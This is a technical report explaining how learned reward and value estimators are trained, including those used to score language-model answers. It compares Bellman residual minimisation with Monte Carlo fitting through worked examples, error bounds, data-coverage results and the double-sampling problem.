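# Training learned reward and value estimators: Bellman residuals compared with error against true values

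## What does an evaluator estimate, and what can it be trained on?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Most methods rely on an evaluator, a learned function that takes a situation and returns a number estimating how well things will turn out from there. Game-playing programs use evaluators to compare positions. Developers of language models use them to score answers during training, and afterwards to choose among several candidate answers. An evaluator can be trained on outcomes, by comparing its predictions with what actually happened. It can also be trained on its own later predictions, because a prediction made now should agree, on average, with the one made a step later. The size of the disagreement, called the Bellman residual, provides an error signal before the outcome is known.

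### States, rewards and values

A language model solving a maths problem writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a Markov decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning. The state is the problem together with the text so far. The action is the next token, and the policy is the rule that picks it, which here is the language model itself. The policy is the only source of randomness, since the next state is always the current one with the new token added. The reward is 0 until the answer is complete, and then 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

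The return from a given point is the sum of the rewards that follow in one particular run. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every further step of delay:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a delay of 100 steps reduces a reward to about 37% of its size. A language model's answers have finite length, so practitioners commonly set γ to 1, and the return is then the final reward, 1 or 0.

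Value is the expected return from a state when a given policy continues: V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]. In the maths example, this is the probability that the model reaches the right answer when it continues from a partial solution. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) calls this the partial solution's success probability. Many algorithms use Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. For a language model, the value of writing any token except the last equals the value of the text with that token added.

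The value of a state depends on the policy that continues from it. Suppose a weak model completes a half-written proof correctly 30% of the time and a strong model 80% of the time. An evaluator that outputs 0.3 is exactly right for the weak model but 0.5 too low for the strong one. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) expresses this as an identity. The error under a new policy equals the error under the old policy, plus the old policy's true success probability minus the new policy's. In this example, that is (0.3 − 0.3) + (0.3 − 0.8) = −0.5. Training keeps changing the policy, so even an evaluator that starts out exact becomes wrong as the true success probabilities change.

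### The Bellman equation and the errors it defines

The return from one step is the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after, Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation, in which s′ is the next state:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′) | s]

For the maths problem, this means that the probability of success now is the average of the probabilities of success after each possible next token, weighted by how likely the model is to write that token.

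The true value function is the only function that satisfies this equation at every state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) derives this from a contraction property. The right-hand side defines an operation that can be applied to any candidate function. Applying it to two candidates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size, so when γ is below 1, the operation cannot leave both unchanged if they differ. If γ is 1 but every run ends within a fixed number of steps, working backwards from the final reward gives the same conclusion. This uniqueness makes the equation attractive as a training target.

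Let V̂(s) be the evaluator's prediction. Three errors then need separate names:

- Bellman residual: ε(s) = V̂(s) − E[r + γV̂(s′) | s]
- TD error, for temporal difference: δ = V̂(s) − (r + γV̂(s′)), from one sampled step
- Value error: Δ(s) = V̂(s) − V(s)

The average TD error at a state is its Bellman residual. This report follows *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) in subtracting the target from the prediction, so a positive value error is an overestimate. Some papers, including *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025), subtract the prediction from the target instead.

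Suppose an evaluator gives 0.6 to a half-written solution. The language model is about to pick one of two methods with equal probability, and the evaluator gives 0.9 to the text after the first method and 0.1 to the text after the second. The TD error is −0.3 if the model picks the first method and 0.5 if it picks the second, and the Bellman residual is their average, 0.1. If the first method actually succeeds only 70% of the time, and the estimate for the second is correct, the true value of the half-written solution is 0.4. The value error is then 0.2, twice the residual. The residual can be computed from the evaluator's outputs and the model's probabilities alone, but computing the value error requires the true value.

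The true value is normally unavailable because it is an average over everything that might happen next, and a single run shows only one outcome. Fujimoto and colleagues call value error "often unmeasurable" because true values require full knowledge of the environment. With a language model, the rules of the environment are completely known, but the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length, so summing over them is infeasible. One can, however, restart the model from the same text N times and count the K successes. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats K/N as a noisy estimate of the success probability and warns against taking it for the probability itself. For a true value of 0.5 and eight continuations, the standard deviation of K/N is about 0.18, so three or five successes would be unremarkable. A hospital that wants to predict patients'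 long-term outcomes cannot get even this estimate, because it cannot treat the same patient repeatedly from the same starting condition.

### What the evaluator can be trained on

An evaluator can be trained with any of three losses. Each is a squared difference averaged over the data, and they differ in the quantity being subtracted.

| Method | Squared difference | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo fitting | (V̂(s) − G)² | Runs followed to their outcome, under the policy being evaluated |
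| Residual minimisation | (V̂(s) − E[r + γV̂(s′)])² | Single steps: state, action, reward, next state |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | (V̂(s) − [r + γV̄(s′)])², where V̄ is a frozen copy of V̂ | Single steps, as above |

Monte Carlo fitting looks at first as if it should fail in the maths example, since every label is 0 or 1 and the right prediction is usually neither. It works because the expected loss at a state splits into two parts:

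E[(V̂(s) − G)²] = (V̂(s) − V(s))² + Var(G | s)

The variance term does not depend on the evaluator, so the prediction that minimises the loss also minimises the squared value error. If the true value is 0.25, the best prediction is 0.25, and its expected loss of 0.1875 is entirely irreducible noise. Training can therefore reduce value error even though nobody observes it, provided that the evaluated policy generated the runs.

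The two losses based on the Bellman equation do not need finished runs and can use off-policy data, meaning data collected by another policy. When the evaluator scores state-action pairs, the recorded action can come from any source, and only the next action, used in the target, must come from the policy being evaluated. The version of residual minimisation that Fujimoto and colleagues give squares the TD error of each sampled step, which equals the squared residual only when that step involves no randomness.

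Residual minimisation and fitted Q-evaluation differ in which predictions gradient descent can change. In residual minimisation, it can close the gap by changing the earlier prediction, the later one or both. In fitted Q-evaluation, the later prediction comes from the frozen copy, which the algorithm refreshes at intervals, so gradient descent changes only the earlier one. Temporal-difference learning also holds its target fixed during each update. Fitted Q-evaluation and temporal-difference learning both bootstrap, using the estimator's own later predictions as training targets.

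*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) writes the Monte Carlo and temporal-difference losses for a language model with γ = 1 and a single final reward. The Monte Carlo loss regresses the prediction at every token onto that reward. The temporal-difference loss regresses each prediction onto the one at the next token, except the last, which it regresses onto the observed reward. In a 500-token answer, 499 of the temporal-difference targets are therefore the evaluator's own predictions.

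### Consistency, calibration and accuracy

An evaluator is internally consistent if its Bellman residuals are zero, meaning that its predictions agree with one another and with the rewards along the way. It is calibrated if the average outcome among all cases given the same prediction equals that prediction. For example, 70% of the solutions scored 0.7 are correct. Accuracy is the strictest requirement when applied to each state separately, because each prediction must then equal that state's true value.

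Calibration is easy to mistake for accuracy. Imagine a collection of partial solutions, half of them sound with a true value of 0.9 and half of them flawed with a true value of 0.1. Overall, 50% lead to a right answer. Three evaluators score them:

| Evaluator | Score if sound | Score if flawed | Average calibration gap | Mean squared value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 |
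| Timid | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Exact | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The base-rate evaluator is perfectly calibrated, since half of the cases it scores at 0.5 succeed, but it cannot tell a sound solution from a flawed one. The timid evaluator is miscalibrated, but it ranks every pair correctly and comes closer to the true values. Park and colleagues note a weakness in the usual binned measures of calibration error, which are zero for a predictor that returns the dataset average for every input.

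Van der Laan and Kallus bound value error by the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error, multiplied by a factor that grows as γ approaches 1 and as the data diverge from the states that matter. Refinement error is the error that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the evaluator's outputs. The timid evaluator has none, because changing 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.1 corrects it completely. The base-rate evaluator gives every case the same output, so no relabelling can help it. The calibration error in this bound compares predictions with average one-step Bellman targets, so it is zero for every fully consistent evaluator. It can also be zero when errors at individual states cancel out.

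Checking consistency can also miss errors in the maths example. An evaluator that returned 0.95 for every text would have a residual of zero at every token before the last, however many answers were wrong, because no reward arrives before then and the prediction never changes.

How accurate an evaluator's probabilities must be depends on their use. Choosing the best of several generated answers requires only their ranking, so, as Park and colleagues observe, the evaluator can distort the true probabilities as long as it preserves their order. Deciding how many answers to generate requires accurate probabilities. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one right answer takes log(0.05)/log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up. For p = 0.5, that is five. If the evaluator reported 0.9 instead, the formula would give two, and the real chance of success would be 75%.

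### Reward models, critics and process reward models

Developers of language models use several kinds of evaluator, which often share an architecture (a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score) but differ in what the score should mean. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard reward model as one that scores whole answers and is trained on pairs of answers, where a person or another model preferred one answer in each pair. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 give 73%, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Because only differences matter, the raw score has no natural zero, and one must fix a scale before checking whether it matches an average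 outcome.

An outcome reward model should output, at every token, the probability that the final answer is correct. Each token's training label is the correctness of the finished answer, so the method is closely related to Monte Carlo fitting but uses a different loss. A critic is a value estimator that helps to train a policy. It should output the expected remaining return from each point under the current policy. The training algorithm subtracts this estimate from the return actually obtained to see whether an action did better than expected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes the difference between the two partly to the source of their targets. The outcome model's targets come from a fixed set of labelled answers, while the critic's come from fresh runs of the changing policy.

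A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a solution, and what the scores mean depends on the training labels. Yang and colleagues describe models trained on human judgements of each step and others trained on labels from sampled continuations. Human annotators can mark a step as correct even if it doesn't help solve the problem. Labels from continuations measure the chance of eventual success, which may stay high after an arithmetic error that the model generating the solution is likely to correct. A process reward model trained on continuation labels is effectively a value estimator, and its scores apply to another policy only to the extent that both policies succeed from the same partial solutions.

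Any evaluator that is supposed to predict outcomes can be trained to match either its own later predictions or the actual outcomes. Single steps are plentiful and easy to collect. Outcomes arrive late, vary from run to run, and in some settings never arrive. The question is whether training for a small Bellman residual yields an evaluator that is internally consistent but numerically wrong, and what disadvantages fitting to outcomes has instead.

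## Does a small Bellman residual mean the values are accurate?

A Bellman residual of zero at every state guarantees accurate values, but a small nonzero residual guarantees much less because errors at successive states can cancel. If the data leave out some of the states that matter, even a residual of zero on all the data may guarantee nothing. These limits apply even when the residuals are exact, without sampling noise.

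### Zero residual at every state

Suppose every run visits three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃, in that order. The run ends after s₃, with a 0.6 probability of a reward of 1 and a reward of 0 otherwise. There are no other rewards and γ is 1, so the true value of each state is 0.6. The states could be three stages of a maths solution, with the model's chance of success the same at each stage.

An evaluator with zero residual at all three states predicts their values correctly. It must predict 0.6 at s₃, because the only thing that follows is a reward that averages 0.6. It must then predict the same value at s₂ as at s₃, and the same value at s₁ as at s₂. Only the residual at s₃ compares a prediction with a real reward, while the other two compare predictions at successive states.

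To relate the residual to the value error in general, write the prediction as the true value plus the value error, V̂(s) = V(s) + Δ(s), and put this into the definition of the residual:

ε(s) = V(s) + Δ(s) − E[r + γV(s′) + γΔ(s′) | s]

By the Bellman equation, V(s) equals E[r + γV(s′) | s], so these terms drop out:

ε(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s′) | s]

The Bellman residual is the value error at the current state minus the discounted value error expected at the next state. Fujimoto and colleagues base most of their analysis on this identity, which they write for state-action pairs.

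When γ is below 1, the contraction property ensures that only the true values have zero residual everywhere. According to HTW Dresden's university course notes, *Bellman Equations and Optimal Policies*, the equations may have more than one solution when γ is 1. For example, if a state leads back to itself forever without reward, its equation reduces to V̂(s) = V̂(s), which any number satisfies. The three-state chain has only one solution because every run reaches the final reward.

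### Errors that cancel

In the identity, value errors of the same sign at successive states subtract from each other, while errors of opposite sign add up. Three evaluators for the chain show how much this matters:

| Evaluator | Predictions | Value errors | Residuals | Mean squared residual | Mean squared value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
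| Zigzag | 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Sloping | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.047 |

The flat and zigzag evaluators have the same mean squared residual, but the flat one has nine times the mean squared value error. The flat evaluator is wrong by 0.3 at every state, yet its residual is nonzero only at the last state. The zigzag evaluator is never wrong by more than 0.1, but its errors alternate in sign, so its residuals at s₁ and s₂ are twice as large as its value errors. The sloping evaluator has a third of the zigzag evaluator's mean squared residual but more than four times its mean squared value error, so the two measures rank these evaluators in opposite orders.

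When the value error shrinks steadily along a chain, the Bellman residual understates it more as the chain gets longer. Suppose the prediction at the start of a T-step chain is 0.3 too high and the error shrinks by an equal amount at each step until it reaches zero at the end. Every residual is then 0.3/T, and the mean squared residual is 0.09/T², which is 0.00000036 for a 500-token answer. But the mean squared value error approaches 0.03 as T grows. No predictions with the same starting error have a smaller mean squared residual, because the residuals along the chain must add up to 0.3 and an even split minimises the sum of their squares.

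Training on the residual can therefore greatly reduce the loss without correcting the prediction at the start. A flat evaluator that gives 0.9 throughout the 500-token answer has a mean squared residual of 0.00018. Changing its predictions to the sloping pattern cuts this loss by 99.8%, but the evaluator still starts at 0.9 on a problem that the model solves 60% of the time. The average value error does improve, because the later predictions move towards 0.6.

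A learned evaluator is also likely to make errors of the same sign on consecutive states, because a partial solution and the same text with one more token are nearly identical. If it overrates one, it will probably overrate the other by a similar amount, and the two errors will cancel almost completely in the Bellman residual.

Fujimoto and colleagues construct examples of the same effect for any environment. One evaluator overestimates every value by exactly 1. Another is also wrong by 1 everywhere, but a coin toss decides the sign of each error. With γ = 0.99, the constant overestimate has a residual of 0.01 at every state, whereas the random errors produce an average absolute residual of 1. A constant overestimate of 100 would also have an average absolute residual of 1, although it is 100 times less accurate than the evaluator with random errors.

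The ranking can also be wrong at every state-action pair at once. With γ = 0.99 again, a constant overestimate of 100 has a residual of 1, while random errors of ±1.99 have an average absolute residual of 1.99. The constant overestimate has about half the residual but about 50 times the value error. Scaling up all the errors by the same factor widens both gaps, so Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the evaluator with the lower residual can be worse by an arbitrarily large margin.

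### Recovering the value error from the residuals

The identity also works in reverse. Rearranged, it reads Δ(s) = ε(s) + γE[Δ(s′) | s]. Replacing Δ(s′) with the same expression for the next state, and continuing to the end of the run, gives

Δ(s) = E[ε(s₀) + γε(s₁) + γ²ε(s₂) + … | s₀ = s]

An evaluator's value error at a state is the discounted sum of the residuals along the policy's path from that state. The definition of value has the same form, with rewards in place of residuals.

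The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). Dividing by that total turns them into a probability distribution over future states, called the discounted occupancy and written d(· | s). One can picture it as following the policy and stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ. The occupancy of a state is the chance of stopping there. Fujimoto and colleagues' formula is then

Δ(s) = E[ε(s̃)] / (1 − γ), with s̃ drawn from d(· | s)

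If runs end after a fixed number of steps, the sum of the discount weights over the remaining steps replaces 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 1 and T steps left, the value error is T times the average residual over those steps. For the flat evaluator at s₁, that is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. For the zigzag evaluator, the residuals 0.2, −0.2 and 0.1 add up to its error of 0.1.

The residuals in this formula keep their signs, so positive and negative ones can cancel. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) stresses this for its version of the formula, which gives the error in the average predicted value at the start of a run. That error equals the average residual over the policy's occupancy, divided by 1 − γ, with no square or absolute value. In the three-state chain, predictions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6 have residuals of 0.3, −0.3 and 0. Their mean squared residual is 0.06, twice that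 of the flat evaluator, but the prediction at the start is exactly right.

The signs of the TD errors also explain how residual minimisation differs from Monte Carlo fitting. Along one finished run, the discounted TD errors add up to V̂(s₀) − G₀, the first prediction minus the observed return, because every later prediction cancels. Monte Carlo fitting squares this sum, whereas residual minimisation squares each error before adding. Residual minimisation therefore doesn't distinguish 500 small errors in the same direction from 500 in alternating directions, even though only the former accumulate.

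### How wide the bounds are

Without the signs, the residual gives only a range for the value error. Let C be the largest absolute residual at any state-action pair. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that

C/(1 + γ) ≤ largest absolute value error ≤ C/(1 − γ)

They give the same two limits for the average absolute value error, with C now the average absolute residual. For C = 1, the limits are as follows:

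| γ | Smallest value error | Largest value error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 100 | 199 |
| 0.999 | 0.5003 | 1,000 | 1,999 |

Neither limit can be tightened in general. Overestimating every state's value by the same amount reaches the upper limit in any environment. If two states each lead to the other, errors that alternate in sign between them reach the lower limit.

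With γ = 0.99, an average absolute residual of 1 is thus compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. We can be sure from the residuals alone that one evaluator is more accurate than another only if its average residual is more than 199 times smaller. A trained evaluator and an untrained one can differ by that much, but two reasonable candidates rarely will.

Fujimoto and colleagues state the bounds on the averages for the discounted occupancy, but a step in their proof works only for a distribution that stays the same when the policy takes another step. This is true of the policy's stationary distribution, which weights each state by its long-run share of visits, but generally not of the discounted occupancy from a fixed start. Suppose a long chain has a residual of 1 at the state 200 steps from the start and zero residuals elsewhere. With γ = 0.99, the average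 absolute value error over the discounted occupancy is 201 times the average absolute residual, which exceeds the stated limit of 100. This problem does not affect the bounds on the largest errors.

The upper bound on the largest error is much older. *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point or minimize the Bellman Residual?* (Scherrer, 2010) credits it to work by Leemon Baird and Ronald Williams in the early 1990s, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Bellman Residual Minimization* (Maillard, Munos and colleagues, 2010) cites Williams and Baird (1994). The bound follows from the identity in one line. At the state where the absolute value error reaches its maximum M, M is at most the largest residual plus γM, so M is at most the largest residual divided by 1 − γ.

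*CC-AOS* (2026) proves a corresponding result for undiscounted optimal stopping problems of fixed length, in which a decision-maker chooses at each step whether to stop at a known cost or incur a cost to continue. If the evaluator is exact at the final step, its error with h steps left is at most the sum of the largest residuals at each of those h steps. With residuals of up to 0.001 per step, the bound over 500 steps is 0.5, which does little to narrow down a probability of success.

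Similar limits hold when the target is the optimal value function, which assumes the best available action at every step instead of a fixed policy. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (Lee and Yang, 2026) shows that if D is the sum of squared value errors over n state-action pairs, the sum of squared residuals lies between (1 − γ)²D/n and (1 + γ)²nD. With 100 pairs and γ = 0.99, these limits are 0.000001D and about 396D. Zero residual still implies zero value error, but a small residual only very loosely limits how large the error can be.

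### Bounds for averages over the data

A bound that depends on the largest residual is hard to use because training rarely controls that residual. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, criticises worst-case bounds in general for this reason. Most function approximators minimise a weighted average of squared errors, which can be small even when the error at one state is large. In the 500-token example, the flat evaluator's mean squared residual is 0.00018, but its largest residual is 0.3.

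Scherrer therefore gives a version for weighted averages. Let ξ be a set of positive weights on the states that add up to 1, for instance each state's share of the data. The root mean square, or RMS, is the square root of the weighted average of the squares. Then

RMS value error ≤ √C(ξ)/(1 − γ) × RMS residual

The concentration coefficient C(ξ) is the largest value, over all pairs of states i and j, of the probability of moving from i to j divided by the weight of j. Scherrer's text has the weight of i in the denominator, but the proof requires that of j. The coefficient is large if the policy can move with high probability to a state with little weight. A large error in such a state would barely affect the average residual but would feed into the value of the state before it.

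Scherrer concludes that minimising the residual is sound because the residual controls the value error up to a constant, but that constant can be very large. With equal weights on 10,000 states, a single deterministic transition makes C(ξ) equal to 10,000. If γ is 0.99, the bound then allows an RMS value error up to 10,000 times the RMS residual. The actual ratio may be far smaller, since the bound covers the worst arrangement of errors.

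Maillard and colleagues use a coefficient that depends on all the states the policy reaches, not just on single transitions. It becomes infinite if the policy reaches states to which the data distribution gives no weight. The bound then doesn't limit the value error, however small the residual is.

### Missing transitions

If the last transition is missing from the three-state chain's data, only the steps from s₁ to s₂ and from s₂ to s₃ remain. Cutting runs off before the final answer would leave such a gap. The flat evaluator's only nonzero residual was at s₃, so its predictions of 0.9 now satisfy both remaining equations exactly. Any other constant, such as 0.1, would also satisfy them, because the two equations have three unknown predictions and neither contains a reward that could determine their level.

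Monte Carlo fitting cannot use these data because none of the runs has an outcome. Residual minimisation can use them, but it may reach zero loss with a value error of any size. Someone preparing labels for Monte Carlo fitting would notice the missing outcomes, but could not detect them from a training curve that falls to zero.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the policy can reach a state-action pair outside the dataset from some pair inside it, then infinitely many evaluators have zero residual on the whole dataset but are wrong about at least one pair in it. The prediction for the missing pair is used as a target for other predictions, but no residual is computed for that pair itself. An evaluator can therefore give it any value and adjust the predictions for the observed pairs to agree.

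Their smallest example has one recorded transition with a reward of 0, in an environment where every true value is 0. With γ = 0.99, predicting 99 for the current state and 100 for the next one gives a residual of zero, as do the correct predictions of 0 and 0. The residual can also be large when the current state's value is correct. If the evaluator predicts 0 for the current state and −100 for the next one, which has no recorded transition of its own, the residual is 99.

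Each transition gives one equation, linking the prediction for the recorded action to the prediction for the action that the evaluated policy would take next. If another policy collected the data, that next action may be missing from the data, so a larger dataset can have as many missing pairs as recorded ones. Fujimoto and colleagues point out in their conference slides that N transitions can then give N equations in 2N unknowns. With more data of the same kind, each new transition can add one equation and two unknowns.

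*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a case with four state-action pairs. The owner of an engine can keep or replace it, at low or high mileage, and the policy under evaluation keeps it at low mileage and replaces it at high mileage. The data cover every pair except replacement at high mileage. Setting the missing estimate 10 units too high and solving the three remaining equations gives zero residual on every observed pair, with these errors:

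| Mileage and action | In the data? | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| High, replace | No | 10.00 |
| High, keep | Yes | 9.00 |
| Low, keep | Yes | 8.18 |
| Low, replace | Yes | 7.36 |

The true value of keeping at low mileage is 5.34, but the estimate is 13.53. The identity implies that when the residual is zero, each observed pair's error equals the discounted average error of the pairs that come next. The error at the missing pair therefore passes back to all the others, and discounting shrinks it by only a tenth at each step.

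The evaluator's flexibility also matters. If it had to give both states in the single-transition example the same score, 0 would be the only solution, since no other number equals 0.99 times itself. Jiang and Xie show more generally that a restricted class of evaluators needs less data coverage. If predictions are weighted sums of known features, the data need to cover the combinations of features that the policy encounters but can omit many individual states. The restriction helps only if it suits the problem. If the two states had different true values, a shared score would be wrong. The neural networks that Fujimoto and colleagues study are flexible enough to fit the observed equations almost exactly, so this protection is weak for them.

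### What full coverage guarantees

The case for the residual is strongest when the data come from the evaluated policy and cover everything it does. Taking absolute values in the occupancy formula gives

|Δ(s)| ≤ E[|ε(s̃)|] / (1 − γ), with s̃ drawn from d(· | s)

The right-hand side is an on-policy residual loss, except that it includes a constant and uses absolute values instead of squares. Driving the residual to zero must therefore drive the value error to zero. Fujimoto and colleagues accept on this basis that the residual is a valid objective for on-policy training. They compared evaluators trained by the same method on datasets with different amounts of action noise. The residual and the value error, both measured on on-policy data, were strongly correlated in nearly every case. The residual is less reliable for comparing evaluators, because different training methods can leave errors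 that cancel to different degrees.

Jiang and Xie extend the guarantee to data from other policies. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of a state-action pair's share of the policy's occupancy to its share of the data. The error in the average starting value is at most the RMS residual on the data, multiplied by the square root of this coefficient and divided by 1 − γ. On-policy data weighted by the discounted occupancy have a coefficient of 1. If a pair makes up 4% of the occupancy but 1% of the data, the coefficient is at least 4, and the bound is at least twice as large for the same residual. If the data omit that pair, the coefficient is infinite. For the values to be accurate at states other than the starting ones, the data must also cover what the policy does from those states.

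*Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016) tests the effect of coverage when the aim is to find a good policy. It compares policies chosen to minimise the residual with policies chosen to maximise value directly, while moving the training data away from the states that an optimal policy would visit. Minimising the residual did as well only when the data matched those states exactly, and its results got much worse as the mismatch grew. In practice, one does not know the ideal distribution because it depends on the optimal policy. The right distribution is easier to get when evaluating a fixed policy, because running the policy produces it.

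Another argument for minimising the residual is that the training is stable. Lee and Yang note that methods which repeatedly apply the Bellman equation can fail to converge when the evaluator is an approximation. Residual minimisation gives gradient descent a single fixed loss to reduce, and for linear evaluators they prove that a suitable version of it approaches points where the loss has no downhill direction. The residual may still be large at such a point, and even a small residual does not guarantee a small value error.

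Language models can generate on-policy data at will, and every finished answer includes the final reward, but the residual still has to be very small to guarantee accurate values. With γ = 1, the error at the start of a 500-token answer is at most 500 times the average absolute residual over the answer. Guaranteeing a starting prediction within 0.01 of the true success probability therefore requires an average absolute residual of 0.00002 or less. If the evaluator scores only the problem and the ends of ten reasoning steps, a run contains about eleven comparisons instead of 500, and an average of about 0.0009 is enough.

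## Why is the residual hard to minimise from samples, and when is it not?

A dataset usually records only one next state for each step, which gives a TD error rather than the Bellman residual. TD errors average to the residual, but their squares do not average to the squared residual. This difference distorts training whenever the next state is uncertain and the evaluator scores the possible next states differently.

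### The variance inside the loss

The average square of any random quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so at any state s

E[δ² | s] = ε(s)² + Var(r + γV̂(s′) | s)

The half-written solution from the earlier example has TD errors of −0.3 and 0.5, whose squares average 0.17. The squared residual accounts for only 0.01 of this. The other 0.16 is the variance of the two later scores, 0.9 and 0.1.

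Unlike the variance in the Monte Carlo loss, this variance depends on the evaluator, because the target includes the evaluator's own prediction. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss by moving the predictions 0.9 and 0.1 closer together, even if both are correct. According to Jiang and Xie, this dependence is why minimising the squared TD error and minimising the squared residual lead to different evaluators.

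Random rewards are harmless on their own because their noise only adds a constant to the loss, as when a human grader scores a finished answer inconsistently. When rewards depend only on the state and action, the extra term is γ² times the variance of the predicted value of the next state (Kang and Jang, 2025, *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization*).

A small textbook example shows how far the distortion goes. Every run starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability. From B the run always ends with a reward of 1, and from C it always ends with 0. With γ = 1, the true values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Writing a, b and c for the predictions, the expected sum of squared TD errors over a run is

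½[(a − b)² + (b − 1)²] + ½[(a − c)² + c²]

Setting the three derivatives to zero gives a = (b + c)/2, b = (a + 1)/2 and c = a/2. The solution is a = 1/2, b = 3/4 and c = 1/4.

| Evaluator | A | B | C | Squared TD errors per run | Residuals at A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Minimiser of squared TD error | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0, −1/4, 1/4 |

The true values have twice the loss of the wrong ones because they require a jump of 1/2 on leaving A. The minimiser splits that jump into two steps of 1/4, which give a smaller total when squared. More data would not help, since the calculation already uses exact expectations. A more flexible evaluator would not help either, since this one already has a separate number for each state. The wrong values are also not internally consistent, since their residuals at B and C are not zero.

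The effect grows with the delay between an event and its outcome. Suppose nine states, instead of one, lie between the fork and the reward on each branch. On the winning branch, the minimiser then spreads the rise from 0.5 to 1 evenly over ten steps, so the first state gets 0.55 although success is already certain. With 99 states it gets 0.505. An evaluator trained this way would barely lower its estimate after a fatal mistake near the beginning of a long solution.

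### When different states look the same

Exact residuals would fix the example above, but not a slightly altered version in which half the runs start in A₁, which always leads to B, and half start in A₂, which always leads to C. The evaluator receives the same input in A₁ and A₂, so it must give them the same score a. The inputs and rewards alone are indistinguishable from those in the original example: an apparent A, then B or C equally often, then a reward of 1 or 0.

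The residuals, however, differ. Every transition in the altered process is certain, so the residual is a − b at A₁ and a − c at A₂. Neither residual averages over B and C, so the mean squared residual becomes the same function whose minimiser was 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4. In the original process, the residual minimiser is 1/2, 1 and 0. The two processes therefore generate identical data but have different residual minimisers, and no algorithm can determine from the data which one to return.

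In this sense, the Bellman error is not learnable. Patterson, White and White (2021), in *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, call this an identifiability problem and credit the result to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook. It is separate from the double sampling problem, because a second sample of the next state after A₁ would be B again.

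The value error is easier to minimise from samples. In the altered process A₁ is worth 1 and A₂ is worth 0, so any score they share is wrong for at least one of them, whereas in the original process a score of 1/2 is exactly right. We cannot tell from the data which process produced them, so the size of the value error is not learnable either. But the same predictions, 1/2, 1 and 0, minimise it in both processes, and Monte Carlo fitting finds them.

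A language model's evaluator normally reads the whole text so far, which is the complete state. Hidden differences appear once the model acts on something outside the text. For example, two runs of a coding agent may have identical transcripts but different files on the server. A network can also represent two different texts almost identically. The residual minimiser is then identifiable in principle, but it can still be wrong, as in the altered example.

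### Replacing the missing sample

The double-sampling problem is named after its most direct remedy, which is to draw two next states independently from the same starting state and compute a TD error from each. Both errors average to ε(s), and because they are independent, their product averages to ε(s)². For the half-written solution, the product is 0.09 a quarter of the time, 0.25 a quarter of the time and −0.15 otherwise, which averages to ε(s)² = 0.01.

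Jiang and Xie trace this method to Leemon Baird's 1995 work and note that it needs a simulator. A language model can restart from the same text, but the evaluator then has to score both continuations, and the products are noisier than ordinary squared errors because many of them are negative.

Without a simulator, a second learned function can stand in for the second sample. András Antos and colleagues proposed the version that Jiang and Xie describe. An auxiliary function g(s) learns to predict the sampled target. If it learns perfectly, its remaining squared error is the unwanted variance, which can be subtracted:

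E[ε²] = E[δ²] − min over g of E[(g(s) − r − γV̂(s′))²]

For the true values in the A, B, C example, the squared TD error at A is 1/4. The best g(A) is 1/2, and its squared error is also 1/4, so the difference is correctly zero. Because g's error is subtracted, minimising it maximises the difference. This makes training a minimax problem, which adjusts the evaluator to reduce the difference and g to increase it.

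Patterson and colleagues describe an equivalent form, which Bo Dai and colleagues introduced in 2017 and extended a year later in an algorithm called SBEED. It uses the fact that

ε(s)² = max over h of [2hε(s) − h²]

The best choice of h is ε(s). For a residual of 0.1, h = 0.1 gives 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, which is the squared residual. Because the residual is now multiplied by h instead of squared, a single TD error can replace it without bias. SBEED uses this to train a policy and a value function together.

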